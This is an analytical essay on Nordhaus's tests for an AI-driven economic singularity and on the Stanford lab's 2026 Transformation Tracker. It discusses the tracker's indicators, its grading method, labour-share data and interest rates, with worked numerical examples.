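Nordhaus simulates an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that becomes 10 percent more effective each year. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages are also rising by 200 percent a year in year 80, although workers by then receive a very small share of total income. In this model, a falling labour share indicates automation but not falling pay.

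Consumers could also speed up growth by moving their spending towards products that are quickly getting cheaper, the reverse of Baumol's cost disease. Nordhaus checked 89 categories of US consumer spending from 1929 to 2012 and found that spending had shifted slightly away from such products, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a strong shift towards fast-improving products could not produce runaway growth in the model, so the six tests concern production.

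### Six tests and their results

| What to measure | What the model predicts | US data in the 2017 draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above one | Close to one, on an uncertain side of it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Keeps rising | TFP grew 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014, with no acceleration | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100 percent | Rose about 0.5 points a year after 2000 | Positive |
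| Capital relative to output | Rises faster and faster | Fell slowly after 1960, then stayed nearly constant | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100 percent | Rose, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Productivity growth that official figures miss | Appears in industries that use computers | No broad acceleration in those industries up to 2014 | Negative |

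The last test addresses the common objection that statistics understate how much computers have improved. If a bank's computers improve more than the figures show, the bank will seem to produce more from the same inputs, and its measured TFP will grow faster. Nordhaus found no general sign of this outside the information technology industries.

Nordhaus defined a singularity as growth above 20 percent a year, which the simulation reaches when capital's share of income is about 80 percent. If that share kept rising at 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to reach 80 percent of all capital. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, but in the published version he calls this conclusion tentative and presents the tests as a way to get early warning. *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces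 the passage.

The failed tests are good evidence that runaway growth had not begun by 2014. The projected dates are much weaker evidence, because they are linear extrapolations of a process that speeds up in Nordhaus's own model.

### The Stanford tracker

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched the Takeoff Tracker, since renamed the Transformation Tracker, which is based on Nordhaus's idea. The lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, had argued in February that AI was already raising US productivity.

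The tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's measures: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains that two of the others, the elasticity and hidden productivity growth, are hard to measure regularly. The tracker also leaves out the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear whether the ratio would rise or fall. It may rise at first if firms accumulate machines before the machines raise output much. It should fall once machines drive growth by themselves, because each machine should then produce ever more.

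For May 2026, the lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports no evidence of transformation in seven indicators, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. The 1 July update raised the grade for interest rates from neutral to mild, which changed the counts to six, four and two. The table sorts the twelve indicators by subject.

| Subject | Indicator | May 2026 | July update |
|---|---|---|---|
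| Growth | Output | Neutral | Neutral |
| Growth | TFP | Neutral | Neutral |
| Growth | Labour productivity | Neutral | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income | Overall share | Strong | Strong |
| Capital's share of income | Electronics, including its suppliers | Neutral | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income | Highest of any industry, including its suppliers | Neutral | Neutral |
| Information capital | Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Mild |
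| Information capital | Software as a share of software and research | Mild | Mild |
| Information capital | Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong | Strong |
| Energy | Growth in primary energy use | Neutral | Neutral |
| Energy | Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Mild |
| Interest rates | Ten-year rate after inflation | Neutral | Mild |

The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation. All three growth indicators are neutral, so they do not support its director's view that a productivity harvest has begun.

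To see how the two supply-chain measures work, suppose a customer pays $100 for a laptop. The manufacturer pays $30 in wages and $40 for parts, and the remaining $30 goes to the owners of its capital. If the parts makers and their own suppliers split the $40 equally between workers and capital, capital receives $30 + $20 = $50, or 50 percent of the price. A capital share of 100 percent would mean that machines made the laptop, its parts and the machines that made the parts, with no paid human work anywhere in the chain. The number of machines could then grow without more workers, which is the mechanism behind most models of explosive growth.

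### How the tracker grades an indicator

The lab first fits a straight trend to each series, usually for 1997 to 2019, and estimates how far and for how long the series tends to stray from it. It then simulates thousands of possible paths after 2019, on the assumption that the underlying trend has been flat since 2010. Finally, it compares the latest one-year average with the simulations:

- At or below the 20th percentile, the indicator counts as evidence against transformation.
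- From there to the 80th percentile, it is neutral.
- From the 80th to the 95th percentile, it is mild evidence.
- At the 95th percentile or above, it is strong evidence.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of a flat trend. Suppose a share has risen by 0.3 points every year since 1997 and usually stays within 1.5 points of its trend. By 2026 it is 4.8 points above its 2010 level, more than three times its usual deviation. The tracker would probably grade this as strong evidence, even though the share has risen at the same rate for almost thirty years.

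Both of the strong indicators are of this type. The lab notes that each continues its historical upward trend. It chose this rule because it regards the persistence of such trends as evidence. That is reasonable for judging whether the economy is moving towards full automation, since a long, slow rise in capital's share could be how it gets there. But neither strong grade shows a departure from an earlier path.

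The opposite happens with information equipment, which gets only a mild grade despite a real change of direction. Its share of business equipment fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since recovered to roughly where it was in the early 2000s. Part of the recovery may reflect higher prices, because the lab uses the current cost of equipment, and Carollo and colleagues report that the data-centre boom has pushed up the price of memory chips. If information equipment were 20 percent of the total and became 10 percent more expensive, its share would rise to 21.6 percent even if businesses had no more of it than before.

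### The falling labour share

Labour's share of income, the counterpart of capital's share, fell further after the tracker's July update. It was 53.0 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). It has averaged about 55.6 percent so far this decade (UA.News, *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%*, 2026).

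Small differences between quarters mean little. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) gives 52.9 percent for the second quarter, and UA.News gives 52.8. If 53.0 percent is the record low, the Bureau of Labor Statistics must have raised its second-quarter figure since. The 2.6-point drop from the decade's average is much larger than these revisions.

Full automation would cause such a fall because a firm without workers pays no wages. Nordhaus gives the example of an aircraft. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but the remaining pilot still earns a wage. If the aircraft needs no pilot, all the income goes to whoever owns it and its software.

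Labour's share also falls whenever output per hour grows faster than real pay per hour, whatever the reason. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose 2.1 percent and real hourly pay rose 1.0 percent. This gap can open for a while when firms work their existing staff harder during a strong year, as the San Francisco Fed's estimates suggest many did in the year to mid-2026.

The longer decline, which began decades before generative AI, has other explanations. Daily Sabah mentions weaker unions and well-paid factory jobs moving abroad. Nordhaus warns that part of the rise in capital's share may come from housing, which affects economy-wide figures, or from poor measurement, since measured capital income includes some income people earn by working.

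Capital's share also includes depreciation, the cost of equipment wearing out, which could matter more as companies buy chips that they must soon replace. A firm with $100 of output might pay $55 in wages and set aside $10 for worn-out equipment, leaving $35 for its owners. Suppose it then invests in short-lived chips, which raise its output to $105 and the amount it must set aside to $15. Labour's share would fall from 55 to 52.4 percent, although wages and the owners' $35 did not change.

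Data on jobs give a rough check on how much of the decline AI could have caused. The lab follows employment at 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP. Since ChatGPT's release, employment has grown by 1.1 percent a year in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 2.0 percent in the least exposed fifth. The most exposed occupations had 38 percent of the jobs, so over almost three and a half years the gap amounts to about 1.2 percent of all employment. If total pay had fallen in proportion while output stayed the same, labour's share would be about 0.7 points lower, roughly a quarter of the drop from the decade's average. This estimate could be too low, because AI could also hold down pay without reducing jobs, or too high, because the gap in jobs may have other causes.

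The contrast is much sharper among workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and grew by 2.0 percent in the least exposed. But workers that age held only 7.4 percent of the jobs in the sample, too few to move the national labour share much.

The supply-chain measures are also evidence against full automation as the cause. If machines were starting to reproduce themselves, electronics would be a natural place for this to appear first, but capital's share there is flat or slightly falling. The highest capital share in any industry is below its peak earlier in the century.

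A stable labour share would not have ruled out automation either. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over about half of all tasks after 1950, yet workers still received most of the income. When tasks are weak links, automating more of them raises capital's share, but cheaper machines lower it, and the two effects can largely cancel out.

### How long until capital receives 80 percent?

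If everything that does not go to workers counts as capital's share, that share is now 47 percent. At Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year, it would take 70 years to rise another 33 points to 80 percent, close to the original date of 2100. Labour's share fell from the decade's average to its latest quarterly level in a little over three years, and at that pace the rise would take about 43 years. From the first to the second quarter of 2026, labour's share fell by 0.8 points as first published, and at that pace capital's share would reach 80 percent in about 2036. The projected date depends on the period used to measure the trend, as it does for productivity growth.

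Nordhaus's model allows a better calculation than a straight line. With an elasticity of σ, the two shares move according to:

capital's share ÷ labour's share = constant × (effective capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

For the share to rise from 47 to 80 percent, the ratio on the left has to increase 4.5-fold, from 0.89 to 4. The table shows how much more effective capital each worker would need, and how long that increase would take at 15 percent growth a year.

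| Elasticity (σ) | Rise in effective capital per worker | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | Capital's share never gets there | |
| 1.25 | 1,870-fold | 54 years |
| 1.5 | 92-fold | 32 years |
| 2 | 20-fold | 22 years |

The data put the elasticity near one but do not show whether it is above or below. A small error in the estimate can therefore change the forecast from a singularity within a few decades to no singularity at all, and quarterly data on the labour share cannot come close to resolving this uncertainty.

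### Interest rates and what investors expect

Interest rates can respond before output does, because they depend partly on what people expect. People who think they will be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. A standard textbook formula is:

real interest rate = impatience + dislike of uneven consumption × expected growth

If impatience is 1 percent and the second number is 1, the interest rate is 3 percent when expected growth is 2 percent, and 11 percent when expected growth is 10 percent. The lab credits Chow and colleagues with formalising this argument in 2025. It adds that rates should also rise because each unit of capital would become more productive.

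The tracker uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds for this indicator. The lab upgraded the indicator from neutral to mild in July, though it kept its comment that rates are high but not decisively outside their historical range. If investors confidently expected double-digit growth over the next decade, rates should have risen far outside that range.

A small chance of such growth would be much harder to detect in interest rates. If investors thought there was a 10 percent chance of 10 percent growth and otherwise expected 2 percent, average expected growth would be 2.8 percent. The interest rate would rise by only 0.8 percentage points under the formula. Heavier government borrowing, central bank policy or the technology companies' own demand for loans could raise rates by the same amount.

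Even a large rise in interest rates would be evidence only of what investors expected, and investors can miss turning points, as professional forecasters have. High rates would be weak support for the claim that growth changed course on 1 January 2026, because they reflect expectations for the next ten years.

### Tests that depend on the model

In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus instead predicts that the return on capital and real interest rates will fall to zero as growth accelerates. This is hard to reconcile with the draft's own equations, in which each unit of capital produces more every year, so the lab's prediction seems better. But an analyst who followed the draft would have counted July's high rates as evidence against a singularity.

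In *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson praises the tests as a good standard for later work but notes that Nordhaus's model of a singularity is far from the only possible one. Hanson also thinks the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one, which would rule out a singularity in Nordhaus's model.

An elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one would not rule out runaway growth in every model. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which more machines produce more data for firms to collect, and more data makes the machines more productive. Data or machines alone can produce only finite growth, but together they can make output infinite in a finite time, even if data has steeply diminishing returns. In this model, capital and labour are hard to substitute at any moment because the economy needs many different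 tasks. Within a single task, however, a machine can replace a person completely, and as machines improve, this eventually matters more than the difficulty of substituting across tasks. An economist who measured the elasticity too early could find it below one and wrongly conclude that runaway growth was impossible.

Economic growth is a more reliable test than the other indicators, because every model of explosive growth predicts that growth will eventually speed up. The others are useful mainly as early warnings, and the models make different predictions about them.

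### How many independent signals?

The twelve indicators overlap, so they provide fewer than twelve separate pieces of evidence. A strong year for output usually lifts labour productivity too. Three other indicators measure the share of software, research or computers in the capital stock. A boom in data-centre construction would raise several indicators at once, including electricity generation and perhaps interest rates.

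Suppose a reading is 2.7 times as likely before a transformation as at other times. Someone who gives transformation a 5 percent chance should raise that to about 12 percent after one such reading. Three independent readings would raise it to about 51 percent. If all three reflect the same data centres, the estimate should stay at about 12 percent.

The same problem affects the count of grades. In July, six of the twelve indicators reached mild or strong. If every trend had been flat since 2010 and the indicators were independent, about 2.4 would reach those grades by chance, and six or more would do so only about 2 percent of the time. But the indicators are not independent, and the two strong ones were rising long before generative AI. Of the other four, two measure information capital and one measures electricity, a pattern that fits an investment boom at least as well as a transformation.

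The cut-offs at the 80th and 95th percentiles are also a matter of judgement. An indicator that moves from the 79th to the 81st percentile gets a different grade, although it has barely changed. Publishing the percentiles beside the grades would make such cases easy to recognise.

### Would it have caught earlier booms?

The lab's account of its method includes no test on earlier booms, and the tracker cannot grade the start of the computer boom because its baseline starts in 1997. For labour productivity, the tracker's chance of detecting a similar boom can still be estimated. The computer boom added about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth, and a four-quarter average has a standard error of about 1 point. In any one year, an equal rise in growth would therefore have about a 70 percent chance of reaching at least a mild grade and a 40 percent chance of reaching a strong one. The real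 chances may be lower, because the baseline includes both the boom and the 2008 recession, which widen the range that the tracker treats as normal.

A false alarm would have been just as likely. Around 2000, information equipment's share was high and productivity was growing fast, so several indicators might have scored well together even though the boom was temporary. The overall capital share and the supply-chain measures might have prevented the mistake, since they are meant to distinguish machines that replace people from machines that help them.

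The lab could find out by fitting its trends to data from 1960 to 1990, where the series go back that far, and grading each of the next fifteen years with the figures available at the time.
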